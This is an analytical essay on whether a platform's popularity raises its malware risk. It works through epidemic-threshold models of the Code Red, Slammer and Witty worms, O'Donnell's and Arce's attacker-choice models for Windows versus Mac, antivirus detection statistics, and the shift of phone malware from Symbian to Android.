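Owners clean, patch or disconnect infected machines, and network operators block the worm's traffic. Suppose infected machines stop spreading the worm at a rate of γ per second, so that the average one stays active for 1/γ seconds. In the standard epidemic model that Zou and colleagues took from the study of infectious disease, the number of infected machines rises only while the number of vulnerable ones exceeds

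N* = γ × 2^32 ÷ s.

With fewer than N* vulnerable machines, each infected machine infects, on average, fewer than one other before someone removes the worm, so the outbreak shrinks from the start. For a worm that makes 1,000 scans a second and lasts an hour on each machine, N* is about 1,200. Such a worm would cause an outbreak in a program with 10,000 vulnerable machines but not in one with 1,000. The simple worm described earlier had a threshold for the same reason.

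The model also gives the fraction z of vulnerable machines that the worm eventually infects. If R = N/N*, and only a few machines have the worm at the start, then

z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

A population 1.1 times the threshold loses about 18% of its machines. At twice the threshold it loses 80%, and at five times it loses 99%. Becoming more common therefore adds a lot of risk near the threshold and almost none far above it. When a program grows from 1.1 to 2.2 times the threshold, each user's risk more than quadruples. Growing from five to ten times the threshold barely changes that risk, though the worm arrives sooner.

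### Code Red and Nimda

The security firm eEye announced a flaw in IIS on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July but spread slowly. Every copy generated the same list of supposedly random addresses, so newly infected machines kept trying addresses that others had already tried. On 19 July, a version that fixed this mistake infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Both versions used the same flaw and could attack nearly the same machines, so a large vulnerable population was not enough to cause a large outbreak.

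Moore and colleagues observed that each infected machine sent about 11 probes a second. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a doubling time of less than 13 minutes, but the real outbreak was slower. Staniford and colleagues fitted a growth rate of 1.8 per hour, which means doubling every 23 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts this worm's doubling time at 37 minutes. Many of the probes were probably repeats to an address that had not answered. The worm ran 99 searches at once, and each could wait up to 21 seconds for a reply. If nearly all of them waited that long, a machine tried only about five new addresses a second, and the formula gives a doubling time of 29 minutes.

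Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, and it started again on 1 August. Its growth rate had fallen from 1.8 per hour in July to 0.7 per hour. Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of the July figure because owners had patched the rest. Since the worm's code had not changed, this is the nearest thing to an experiment on how the number of vulnerable machines affects a worm's spread.

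The direct counts fit less well. Moore and colleagues saw about 275,000 addresses spreading the worm on 1 August, 77% of the July figure. The July outbreak may have missed many vulnerable machines. Staniford and his co-authors thought it had reached nearly all of them, but Zou and colleagues, who allowed for patching and network congestion during the day, estimated that it had reached only about 60% by the time growth levelled off. If roughly 700,000 machines were vulnerable in July, 275,000 would be a little under 40% of them.

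Most of the infected machines belonged to home users and small businesses, although public attention was on large corporations. Such owners may well be slow to install patches, so some of Code Red's success could be due to who ran IIS rather than how many people ran it. The worm also harmed people who did not run IIS. Some routers, modems and printers that it could not infect crashed or restarted when an infected machine sent them its request.

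A second worm, Code Red II, began to exploit the same flaw on 4 August. It directed seven-eighths of its scans at addresses similar to its own, and machines on one network are more likely to run the same software. How fast such a worm spreads depends on how common the vulnerable program is on the local network. It could spread quickly inside a company where the program is standard, even if the program is rare worldwide.

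Nimda, which appeared on 18 September 2001, does not fit the formula, because scanning for servers with an IIS flaw dating from 2000 was only one of at least five ways it spread. It also emailed itself to people, copied itself into shared folders, infected visitors to websites it had compromised, and entered through back doors left by Code Red II. At one Californian laboratory, Staniford and colleagues saw Nimda's connection attempts rise from almost none to nearly 100 a second within half an hour.

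The growth formula leaves out the extra risk from back doors. Nimda's author could break into some machines without finding a new flaw because an earlier attacker had left back doors in them, so the second attack on this common platform took less effort.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software on 25 January 2003, about six months after a researcher found the flaw it exploited. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

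The researchers counted about 75,000 infected addresses and regarded this as a minimum, because errors in how the worm chose addresses hid some victims from their monitors. Early in the outbreak, an infected machine made about 4,000 scans a second. For 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. The observed doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to about 88,000 machines, which is plausible if 75,000 was an undercount.

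Slammer probably infected far fewer machines than Code Red, but the number of infections doubled more than a hundred times as fast because Slammer scanned faster. Code Red had to wait for a machine to answer before it could send its exploit, while Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which it sent without waiting for a reply. The 2003 report on Microsoft attributed Slammer's speed to the predictable software on the next machine. Predictable software was necessary, but it can't explain why Slammer spread so much faster than a worm with several times as many targets.

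After about three minutes, the worm's total scanning rate levelled off at a little over 55 million scans a second because many networks could carry no more traffic. That is about 730 scans a second for each of the 75,000 infected machines, instead of 4,000. Once the networks were full, infecting more machines did little to speed up the outbreak, so there is a limit to how much a worm gains from common software.

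Moore and colleagues concluded in the summer of 2003 that less popular software was no longer safe from worms. Attackers had previously thought a scanning worm unlikely to succeed if only 20,000 machines or fewer were vulnerable, because a random scan rarely finds one. But a worm fast enough to infect 75,000 vulnerable machines in 10 minutes could infect a population of 20,000 in under an hour.

### Witty

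The Witty worm confirmed this the following March. It attacked firewall and monitoring products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), including RealSecure and BlackICE. eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004, and ISS published a warning and a corrected version on 18 March. The worm began to spread on the evening of 19 March, California time. In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) estimate that about 12,000 machines were vulnerable and that Witty infected most of them within 45 minutes. After every 20,000 packets it sent, the worm tried to overwrite a random part of the victim's hard disk, and many machines eventually crashed.

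There was roughly one vulnerable machine for every 358,000 addresses. Averaged over the outbreak, an infected machine made 357 scans a second, which gives a doubling time of about 12 minutes. At the peak of the spread the average was 970, which gives about 4 minutes. The higher rate fits the observed curve much better. Witty had 110 victims in its first ten seconds, and from 110 machines the equation reaches 90% of the population in 42 minutes at 970 scans a second, compared with nearly two hours at 357. Zou and colleagues matched independent measurements with a rate of 1,200, which gives a doubling time of 3.4 minutes. (Shannon and Moore's article gives the number of addresses as 4.3 million, but it must mean 4.3 billion. With 4.3 million, the worm would have doubled every quarter of a second.)

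Measurement error may partly explain the lower average. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) found that the San Diego monitor's internet connection reached capacity after about 800 seconds, and that the monitor then missed around 30% of the packets that should have reached it.

Witty is the main counterexample to the idea that rarity protects software. ISS's customers had bought security software, so they were presumably more careful than most, but the patch was only a day old. A vulnerable ISS machine fared about as badly as a vulnerable SQL Server machine, since each worm infected most of the machines it could reach. But this comparison covers only what happens after somebody releases a worm. One outbreak is weak evidence of how often people write worms for products this rare, and a preference for common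 targets could still make such worms unusual. Witty's author evidently wanted something other than money, since a worm that wrecks its victims' disks soon leaves nothing to exploit.

The fitted model can also be used to estimate Witty's threshold. Zou and colleagues estimated that infected machines ran for an average of 11.1 hours before crashing. At 1,200 scans a second, that gives a threshold of about 90 machines, and Witty had more than 130 times that many targets. The estimate assumes that infections ended only when machines crashed, so the threshold would be higher if owners also cleaned or disconnected their machines.

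With a tenth as many vulnerable machines (1,200) and 970 scans a second, infections would have doubled every 43 minutes, and the worm would have needed about seven hours to do what it did in 45 minutes. That is long enough for people to act. After Slammer, many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. If owners and network operators had stopped the average infected machine after one hour, Witty would have needed about 1,230 vulnerable machines to cause an outbreak, so a population of 1,200 would have narrowly escaped one. Rarity therefore protects against scanning worms, but only users of very rare software could count on it against a worm as fast as Witty.

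### An accidental experiment

A mistake in Witty's code lets us check how much additional scanning matters. Kumar and colleagues found that the worm's address generator never produced about 10% of addresses, produced another 10% twice in each full cycle, and produced the rest once. Some machines therefore received twice as many scans as others by chance.

After 1,000 seconds, Witty had infected about a third of the ordinary addresses that it would infect in its first 75 minutes, and half of the doubly scanned ones. The second figure is close to the 56% that the theory predicts, since a machine with a two-thirds chance of escaping one set of scans has a four-ninths chance of escaping two.

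By the end of the 75 minutes the difference had almost disappeared. The monitor had recorded 10,638 victims among the ordinary addresses and 1,409 among the doubly scanned ones. Allowing for the sizes of the two groups, the doubly scanned addresses had only about 5% more victims per address. Twice as much scanning meant that machines were infected sooner, but it hardly changed their chance of escaping infection, as one would expect in an outbreak so far above its threshold.

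The real spread also depended on which machines were switched on. CAIDA (2004), Shannon and Moore's research group, reported that hundreds more vulnerable machines became active on Saturday morning, local time, with smaller numbers on Sunday and Monday. A machine that was off on Friday night was safe only until its owner turned it on, unless the owner installed the patch first.

### Did Witty have a starting list?

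Witty infected 110 machines in ten seconds, too many for one machine scanning addresses at random to have found. At 970 scans a second, such a machine would have had less than a 3% chance of finding even one victim in that time. Shannon and Moore concluded that the worm's author had either prepared a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled a number of them.

Kumar and colleagues argued that the attacker had used a list of vulnerable machines. Twelve of the machines infected in the first ten seconds had addresses that the worm never scanned, and 110 of the 135 victims at one US military installation appeared in those ten seconds. These machines ran the ordinary Witty code, which suggested that the attacker had not controlled them beforehand. The researchers also identified the machine that probably launched the worm, because it ran different code from all the others. It belonged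 to a customer of a European internet provider. They speculated that the worm's author was an insider at ISS who knew where the products were installed.

Robert Graham of Errata Security disputed this in 2014. Some ISS products monitored whole networks, and Witty could infect a machine running one of them with a packet addressed to any machine on that network. A sensor that monitors 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to receive a scan as a machine with only its own address. The Army base managed sensors at many other bases, which would explain why so many early victims seemed to be in one place.

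The formula supports the idea that sensors could have produced the early jump. Suppose there were 100 of them, each watching 65,536 addresses. Together they would have offered the worm about 6.5 million addresses to hit, more than 500 times as many as the 12,000 vulnerable machines had of their own. At 970 scans a second, infections among the sensors would have doubled every half a second, and the worm would have reached nearly all of them well within ten seconds. (The number of sensors here is invented, and Graham did not know the real one.)

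Graham's best evidence comes from the contents of the worm's packets. Witty sent packets of random length and filled the space after its own code with whatever was in the victim's memory. When an infected machine sent a packet longer than the one that had infected it, the extra part was characteristic of that machine, and its victims passed it on. The launching machine's packets contained no such filling. If that machine had infected 100 machines from a list, there should have been about 100 different patterns immediately after the worm's code, but Graham found two. He also traced four generations of infection within the first third of a second, and about 80% of all victims descended from one machine in the third generation.

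Kumar and his co-authors had rejected the sensor explanation in 2005 because a significant number of the early victims had received no worm packets anywhere in their local block of 65,536 addresses before they started scanning. But if Graham is right about how the Army managed its sensors, the sensors' own addresses were outside the networks they watched, and this test would have missed the packets that infected them. Graham's explanation seems better because it accounts for the same facts without a list, and he also has direct evidence about which machine infected which. He acknowledged that the worm's author could have forged the trail, and said that data on how many sensors the Army had, and how many addresses each one watched, could rule this out.

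The dispute affects how we explain the attacker's choice of software. A list of machines at a military site would suggest that the attacker wanted particular victims and that the product's market share didn't matter. Without a list, we lose that evidence of a targeted attack, and the attacker may just have used a new flaw as soon as it became public.

How Witty reached its first 110 victims matters much less to the conclusion about rare software. If it had started from one machine, without a list or sensors, it would have needed about half an hour to infect that many at 970 scans a second. The whole outbreak would have taken a little over an hour.

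### Worms in package registries

More recent worms have spread without scanning addresses. JavaScript programmers download ready-made code, called packages, from a public registry named npm. In September 2025 a worm nicknamed Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 of these packages, and a second wave followed in November. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it used the key to release infected versions of the programmer's other packages.

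The victims had to use the same registry and keep publishing keys where an installed package could find them, but they did not need to share a flaw of the kind that Slammer and Witty exploited. The size of the address space is irrelevant to such a worm, because each victim leads it directly to the next. The threshold still applies, in that the average victim must pass the worm to at least one more before someone intervenes. Whether that happens depends on how many people install each package and how many packages each of them can publish, so a small registry whose users rely heavily on one another's code could also be above the threshold.

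## Windows and Mac malware

Much of the malware on desktop computers consists of trojans, programs disguised as something useful so that people will install them. Most desktop malware does not scan the internet for victims the way Slammer and Witty did. Trojans do not spread from one computer to another, so a computer is not exposed to them by other computers running the same system. If a system's popularity raises the risk from trojans, it must be because attackers choose to target popular systems.

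Windows and the Mac are the usual test case because their shares have long been very unequal. According to Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, Macs made up less than 1.5% of desktop computers and less than 3.5% of laptops worldwide in 2003, and roughly 7% of all computers by 2012. Over the same years, Kaspersky's count of Mac malware rose from almost nothing to about 250 examples. Attackers may have been following the users, but much else about computers changed in those nine years. There was also a prediction made in advance, which is better evidence.

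### O'Donnell's threshold

Adam O'Donnell, a researcher then at the security company Cloudmark, set out to calculate when criminals would turn to Macs. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used a very simple model. Every computer is worth the same to an attacker. Every Windows user runs antivirus software, which stops 80% of new malware, and no Mac user runs any. (The example from O'Donnell that Arce repeats, mentioned earlier, gives the 80% protection to the Mac instead.)

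Let m be the Mac's share and suppose Windows has the rest. Malware for Windows then succeeds on 0.2 × (1 − m) of all computers, and malware for the Mac succeeds on m of them. The Mac is the better target when

m > 0.2 × (1 − m),

which means a share above one sixth, or 16.7%. That agrees with the paper's own wording, which SecurityBrief Asia quotes. If antivirus software stops a fraction d of attacks instead of 80%, the threshold is

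m* = (1 − d) ÷ (2 − d).

Better protection for Windows therefore makes the Mac attractive at a lower share:

| Attacks that Windows antivirus stops | Mac share at which attackers switch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

This is the attacker's return from earlier without the cost of the exploit.

By May 2011 the threshold seemed close. A fake antivirus program called MacDefender had stolen credit card details from Mac users, and criminals were selling Weyland-Yutani BOT, a kit for building Mac malware. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) compared O'Donnell's figure with two measures of the Mac's share. Gartner, which counted sales, put the share at 9.7% in late 2010. Pingdom, which counted visits to popular websites, found 11.7% to 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries. By Pingdom's measure, Macs had already passed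 the threshold in some of these countries. But the Apple blogger John Gruber had collected confident predictions of a Mac malware epidemic going back to 2004, none of which had come true.

### Flashback

The epidemic came in April 2012, when a trojan called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs. *Musings* (2012), a column in the USENIX magazine *;login:*, put the Mac's share at about 11% at the time and remarked that, by O'Donnell's figures, Mac users should have been safe for a while longer.

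Flashback infected Macs through a flaw in Java, which lets the same program run on different operating systems. Oracle, which owns Java, had already fixed the flaw on other systems, but Apple issued its own version of the patch and took much longer. Andy Greenberg reported a delay of 48 days in Forbes in April 2012, in an article copied on MacSurfer, while Scientific American put it at about three months. Apple had also been 32 days late with a Java patch in 2009. The exploit worked mainly on one platform, as the specificity test requires, but this was because Apple was slow to patch the flaw. The same delay would have given attackers an opening whether Macs had 5% or 20% of the market.

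Flashback was large for a Mac botnet but less so by Windows standards. Scientific American reported that about 17% of Mac users, or roughly 10 million people, had systems too old for Apple's patch. That implies about 59 million Mac users, so Flashback infected a little over 1% of Macs. According to TechRadar's *Macs and malware*, BredoLab, a Windows botnet that collapsed in 2010, had contained 30 million machines, or 3% of Windows computers if there were a billion of them. On these figures, BredoLab had 43 times as many victims as Flashback but infected only about two and a half times as large a share of machines. However, Windows users also faced many other botnets in those years, while Mac users had seen nothing else on Flashback's scale.

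### Refitting the threshold

O'Donnell told Greenberg that the model had been right about attackers but had underestimated antivirus software. In a test by the firm AV-Comparatives that Greenberg looked up, the weakest product detected 93.1% of 300,000 malware samples. If antivirus software stops 93% of attacks instead of 80%, the threshold falls to about 6.5%, which Macs had already passed. The threshold would be 11% if antivirus software stopped about 88% of attacks.

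This revision is hard to count as a success for the model, because Greenberg used the detection rate of the worst product in the test. The best product detected 99.7%, which would put the threshold at 0.3%. The Mac's share was far above that even in 2003, so under the model the epidemic should have come at least nine years earlier. Also, O'Donnell's 80% referred to how well the software stops new malware, which a test on existing samples probably overstates.

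The Mac's share was about as uncertain as the detection rate. *OS X Mass Exploitation*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, put it at just over 5% worldwide in 2011, while Pingdom's highest national figure was 17.6%. A threshold of 5% corresponds to antivirus software that stops 95% of attacks, and one of 17.6% to software that stops 79%. By choosing values within those ranges, someone could make the model fit an outbreak at almost any time from 2011 onwards. O'Donnell's own statements varied too. He told Computerwoche in 2011 that 90% detection would mean a threshold of about 6%, but the simple formula gives 9.1%, so he may have had a fuller version in mind.

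A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware* objected that such an equation can predict only in hindsight. The objection is fair when applied to the number the equation produces. A proper test would have required choosing one measure of market share and one of antivirus performance in 2008, then waiting to see whether the prediction held.

The model also predicts that, wherever the exact threshold lies, all attackers should switch to Macs at once when it is passed, because Macs are then the better target for every attacker. Instead, Mac malware grew gradually and most attackers stayed with Windows. Crowding could explain a gradual change, because attackers who move to the Mac leave more for those who remain on Windows. But if attackers on each platform share its takings, as in the invented example of platforms A and B, and move until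 nobody can gain by switching, about a fifth should already be working on Macs at a Mac share of 5%, when takings are 0.05 from Macs and 0.19 from Windows. Kaspersky had found about 250 pieces of Mac malware by 2012, while one antivirus test alone used 300,000 samples. The two counts may not use the same units, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. Something kept attackers on Windows well past the point where some should have left under O'Donnell's assumptions.

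### Why attackers stayed with Windows

Better security probably does not explain why Macs had less malware than Windows PCs. Securelist pointed out that the "Month of Apple Bugs", a 2007 project to publish flaws in Apple software, had shown that there were flaws attackers could use. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that the Mac had consistently trailed Windows in adopting standard protections. Antti Tikkanen of the antivirus company F-Secure saw little difference between the Mac and recent versions of Windows.

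Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon University told the magazine that criminals had left the Mac alone only because of its small market share. Savage agreed that share mattered, but said attackers respond to it slowly. Writing malware for a new system means learning new skills and slang and acquiring new software. Windows attackers also had tools for writing malware, markets for trading it, infrastructure for distributing it and a large body of published techniques. These had built up over many years because Windows was popular, and a change in market share alone would not move them to another platform.

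Tikkanen described the same thing in terms of cost. Windows malware sold for hundreds or thousands of dollars on the black market, but Mac malware had no real market, so anyone who wanted to attack Macs had to build their own tools. But two people had told Rik Farrow, who wrote the *;login:* column, that there was an active underground trade in Mac malware, though neither would speak on the record.

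O'Donnell admitted that his model left out the cost of switching, and it is easy to add. Let V be what an attacker would earn if an attack succeeded on every computer in the world, and let S be the cost of moving from one platform to the other. A Windows attacker moves to the Mac when

m > (0.2 + S/V) ÷ 1.2,

and a Mac attacker moves back to Windows when

m < (0.2 − S/V) ÷ 1.2.

If switching costs 5% of V, Windows attackers don't switch until the Mac's share passes 20.8%, and Mac attackers stay until it falls below 12.5%. Between those shares, attackers stay on the platform they already target. Two platforms with the same share and security could therefore face very different risks because one used to be more common.

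That makes attackers more like parasites in one respect, because their inertia creates the lag that the Red Queen cycle needs and gives a growing platform a period of safety. But the delay has a different cause. Parasites adapt through selection, whereas a malware writer can see the Mac's share rising and decide whether learning to attack it is worth the trouble. A kit such as Weyland-Yutani BOT lowers S for every buyer at once, so attackers could also arrive suddenly.

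F-Secure attributed the timing of a burst of Mac malware to criminals who had manipulated Google's image search to lead people to infected pages. It argued that market share was only one data point and that the boom would end when Google fixed the problem. On this view, an attacker needs an easy way to reach victims as well as enough of them, and either can set off an outbreak. Flashback fits that explanation well, since Apple's late patch gave attackers an easy way in.

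### Arce's model

O'Donnell took each platform's share as given. In Arce's 2016 model, which appeared in the Journal of Cybersecurity in 2018, users choose as well. Let s be the share of platform 1, p the chance that it resists an attack, and q the same chance for platform 2. An attacker who gets into platform 1 gains s, because a larger platform is a larger prize, and the attempt succeeds with probability 1 − p. It pays only if the user has chosen platform 1. If a fraction σ of users have done so, the expected gain from each platform is

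platform 1: σ × (1 − p) × s

platform 2: (1 − σ) × (1 − q) × (1 − s).

Arce then requires attackers to be right about the market, so that σ = s. Share now appears twice in each expression, which produces the squares in the condition for indifference described earlier, s²(1 − p) = (1 − s)²(1 − q). It follows that

s ÷ (1 − s) = √((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)).

For Windows and the Mac in 2016 the ratio of shares was 12.1, and its square is the earlier figure of 147.

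Counting share twice is reasonable for malware that uses each victim to reach others on the same platform, since a larger platform then offers more victims and makes each one more useful. Arce says he is modelling this kind of malware. For a trojan that steals one person's passwords and doesn't spread, share should count once, and Windows would need to be only 12 times less vulnerable. If share also counted twice in O'Donnell's threshold, the Mac would not become the better target until it had about 31% of the market.

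The model has a worse problem on the users' side. People benefit from using what others use, so Arce measures what users gain from a platform as its market share divided by its rival's, which is 12.1 for Windows and 0.08 for the Mac. Users lose this benefit if an attack on them succeeds. Even if every attacker targeted Windows, people would still be better off with it unless it stopped fewer than one attack in 147. But for attackers to be indifferent between the platforms, Windows has to be 147 times less vulnerable than the Mac, so it has to stop at least 146 attacks in 147. These conditions cannot both hold. Arce assumes that p and q lie in a range where both users and attackers remain divided between the platforms, and in that range the larger platform can never have more than about 59% of the market. The model therefore can't describe Windows and the Mac in 2016, whatever their security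 was.

Where it does apply, it gives an odd result about risk. Suppose both platforms stop half of all attacks. Each then has half the users and half the attackers, and a user on either has a 25% chance of loss. Platform 1 then improves its security and stops 60% of attacks.

| After the improvement | Platform 1 | Platform 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 60% | 50% |
| Share of users | 53% | 47% |
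| Share of attackers | 75% | 25% |
| A user's chance of loss | 30% | 12.5% |

Better security attracts a few more users, who in turn attract many more attackers, so the more secure system ends up riskier to use. People stay because the larger network is worth the risk to them. In theory, this passes the extra-risk test. A researcher who compared only the quality of the two systems would therefore be wrong about which was safer to use.

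### Other models of competing platforms

*Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) models platforms that choose how strongly to defend themselves. An attack is worth a fixed amount v to the attacker whatever the platform's size, and size matters only because attackers earn nothing on a platform without users. When one platform raises its defences, its rival does too. A growing platform has a reason to add defences only if the fraction of attackers who target it exceeds c ÷ 2v, where c is the cost of defence and v is also the platform's loss from a breach. If defence costs $1 million and a breach costs $10 million, the threshold is 5% of attackers. Below the threshold, extra users give the platform no reason to spend more, which may be how rare platforms end up poorly defended.

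How strongly attackers favour the larger platform can determine whether it dominates the market. In a 2014 model by Garcia, Sun and Shen, reviewed by Arce, two platforms set their prices and security over time. If attackers care a lot about market share, the dominant platform's security becomes expensive, the smaller one competes with lower prices and better protection, and their shares move towards equality. If attackers care little, the dominant platform can keep or extend its lead. *Impact of Cyberattacks by Malicious Hackers on the Competition in Software Markets* (Sen, Verma and Heim, 2020) models a market that ends in monopoly when there are no attackers, because everyone wants the software others use. Competition can survive once attackers target more than one platform.

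Windows kept more than 90% of the market through two decades of heavy attack. In the terms of Garcia and his co-authors' model, this suggests that either attackers respond weakly to market share or users respond weakly to attacks. We can't use the models to determine which, because Garcia and his co-authors assume that attackers prefer the larger platform, and in both of Arce's models that preference follows from the payoffs he chose.

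### What antivirus companies detect

Surfshark, a company that sells privacy and antivirus software, has published the most recent direct comparison. TechRadar's *Windows users face six times more malware than Mac owners, Surfshark reveals* (2026) reports that the company's antivirus program recorded 391,305 detections between January and July 2026. Windows accounted for 92% of detections and 66% of users, and the Mac for 8% and 34%. The raw ratio is 11.5 to 1, but Windows users were also nearly twice as numerous. Dividing each platform's detections by its users gives

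(92 ÷ 66) ÷ (8 ÷ 34) ≈ 5.9.

If attackers had spread their efforts in proportion to share, with equal success, this figure would be about 1. The breakdown by type is more informative than the total:

| Type of detection | Share of Windows detections | Share of Mac detections | Windows rate per user ÷ Mac rate per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojans | 46% | 25% | 10.9 |
| Adware (unwanted advertising) | 4% | 3% | 7.9 |
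| Riskware (legitimate but misusable programs) | 19% | 17% | 6.6 |
| Viruses | 9% | 9% | 5.9 |
| Phishing (messages or pages that trick people into giving up secrets) | 3% | 15% | 1.2 |

Phishing is detected at about the same rate per user on Windows and Mac. TechRadar's article says it hits Mac users harder, but it makes up a larger share of Mac detections only because Macs have so few detections of other threats. The argument about fixed costs predicts similar rates, since a phishing page works on any computer with a browser and attackers don't have to rebuild it for the Mac. A trojan has to be written for a particular system, and trojans are detected eleven times as often per user on Windows.

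The phishing figure is also some evidence against the idea that Windows users had more detections because they were more careless or visited worse websites, since they should then have met much more phishing too. This evidence is only suggestive, because the percentages are rounded and the program may not record phishing in the same way on both systems. It also doesn't show whether Windows attracts more trojans because it is common or because it is easier to attack. Surfshark's head of product mentioned popularity first, but also named differences in how the two systems handle permissions and software from other companies.

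Surfshark's figures for the previous year show how much the comparison depends on the number of users on each platform. Surfshark's *Windows users, beware* (2025) reported 419,000 detections on Windows and 60,000 on Macs between January and late August 2025, and described this in its headline as seven times as much malware on Windows. That ratio was not adjusted for the number of users, whereas the "six times" of 2026 was a ratio per user. If Surfshark's customers were divided between the platforms in 2025 as they were in 2026, the rate per user was about 3.6 times as high on Windows. If they were divided like the general public, of whom 71% used Windows and about 15% used Macs, it was 1.5 times as high.

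Those public shares allow another test of O'Donnell's prediction. With 15% for the Mac and 71% for Windows, the Mac has 17.4% of the people who use either system, just over his original threshold, and its share in the United States and Britain is well above that. Windows users still had nearly six times as many detections as Mac users in 2026. O'Donnell could reasonably reply that he assumed Macs had no protection and Apple now builds some in, but that would again mean changing a number after the event.

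### The opposite result

Another antivirus company, Malwarebytes, found more threats on Macs in its *2020 State of Malware Report* (2020), which gave figures for 2019. According to Slashdot's *Apple's Mac Computers Now Outpace Windows In Malware*, the company detected an average of 11 threats on each Mac and 5.8 on each Windows machine, and threats to Macs had risen by 400% in a year. Malwarebytes found about 1.9 times as many threats per machine on Macs as on Windows, whereas in Surfshark's data Macs fared about six times better.

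Popularity can't explain the change, since Windows' share fell from 77% in 2020 to 71% in 2025. The types of software counted explain part of it. Malwarebytes' count included adware and "potentially unwanted programs", such as dubious utilities that come bundled with other downloads. Apple's built-in defences blocked these much less strictly than outright malware. In Surfshark's 2026 sample, adware made up only 3% of Mac detections. Adware is a nuisance, but it is less serious than the theft of a bank password, so a count that weights them equally is a poor guide to which users are in more danger.

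An average also doesn't show how threats are distributed across machines. If one Mac in ten has 110 pieces of adware and the others have none, the average is 11 threats per Mac, but a Mac's risk of having any is 10%. If every Windows machine has six threats, the average is lower than for Macs, but the risk is 100%. Neither company's figures therefore measure the risk per machine. They also don't strictly measure compromises, because an antivirus program that detects a trojan has often stopped it.

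Both companies also see only their own customers. Mac users have traditionally done without antivirus software, so those who install it may be unusually cautious, which would make Macs look safer than they are, or may have installed it because something had already gone wrong, which would make Macs look more dangerous. Independent data on Macs used to be limited as well. Farrow described a 2012 workshop talk by a Symantec researcher whose records covered millions of Windows machines but so few Macs with security software that he had little to say about them. A company that has studied one platform for decades and the other only recently will probably also recognise more of the malware written for the first.

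Comparing only two platforms cannot isolate the effect of market share, even with a perfect count of the malware on each. Windows and the Mac also differ in price, design, typical users and the number of businesses that depend on them.

### Password stealers on the Mac

Recent reports suggest that attackers are focusing somewhat less on Windows. According to a 2026 TechRadar article, Microsoft reported early that year that criminals were bringing infostealers, programs that collect saved passwords and similar data, from Windows to the Mac. Malwarebytes had likewise found that infostealers were becoming a mainstream threat to Mac users. Both companies sell security software and may have an interest in overstating threats, but they compete and see different customers, so their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible.

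The attackers often used fake installers or a trick called ClickFix, in which a web page tells visitors to fix an invented problem by pasting a command into their computer. Because visitors run the malware themselves, the attacker needs no exploit. The trick is easy to adapt to the Mac. It needs a different command and a data-stealing program that runs on a Mac, but the false story and the market for stolen passwords can stay the same. S is therefore small in the earlier formula, and attackers should be willing to move to the Mac at a lower share than before.

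In Surfshark's data, however, the Mac's share of detections fell from 12.6% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, rather than rising as one would expect. The number of Mac detections also fell, from about 250 a day to about 150. Surfshark may have lost Mac customers, or its program may be missing the new malware. Mac users may also have encountered less malware overall but more harmful kinds. Detection counts would not show the increase in harm, because a program that steals every saved password at once counts as a single detection.

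## Phone malware after Android replaced Symbian

Phone malware can show whether attackers move when a different platform becomes the most common, which desktop malware can't because Windows has always had far more users than the Mac. Symbian, the system on Nokia's smartphones, had led the market for about a decade when Google's Android overtook it around the end of 2010. Malware does not seem to have caused the change. DeviceGuru's *Android now #2 in smartphone shipments* reports that the research firm Gartner attributed Android's rise to the many high-end phones from HTC, Samsung and Motorola. Android kept growing while malware for it multiplied, so the case gives no support to the adoption test. It is a good test of reversal, though, because the shares changed for reasons other than malware.

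### How quickly attackers moved

The table compares F-Secure's counts of new threats with each system's share of smartphones sold. The counts combine new malware families, which are groups of malicious programs with similar code, and new variants of old ones. The counts for 2010 and 2011 come from F-Secure's *Mobile Threat Report Q4 2011*, and those for 2012 and 2013 come from The Next Web's *F-Secure* (2014) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Web-loving malware doubles in 2013*. The sales figures are Gartner's, from DeviceGuru for 2010 and Gartner (2014) for 2012 and 2013. For 2011, the table instead uses an estimate of the share of all smartphones that ran Android, from Kaspersky Lab's *Mobile Malware Evolution, Part 5* (2012).

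| Year | Symbian, share of phones | Symbian, share of new threats | Android, share of phones | Android, share of new threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 37.6% | 62% | 22.7% | 11% |
| 2011 | – | 31% | 40–50% | 65% |
| 2012 | at most 6.9% | at most 21% | 66.4% | 79% |
| 2013 | at most 0.9% | 3% | 78.4% | 97% |

(Gartner stopped listing Symbian separately, so its limits for 2012 and 2013 are the shares of all minor systems together. Silicon Republic reported that Symbian had only 4% of threats in 2012. That would leave 17% for systems that few people attacked, so the 4% may cover only part of the year.)

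In 2010 there were more than three times as many new threats for each Symbian phone sold as for each Android phone. Android users had a period of relative safety while their platform grew, as the Red Queen cycle requires, but it was short, ending around mid-2011. From January to May of that year, Kaspersky Lab found 536 new malicious programs for phones, of which 84, or 16%, were for Android. Android's share rose to 71% in July and 98% in December.

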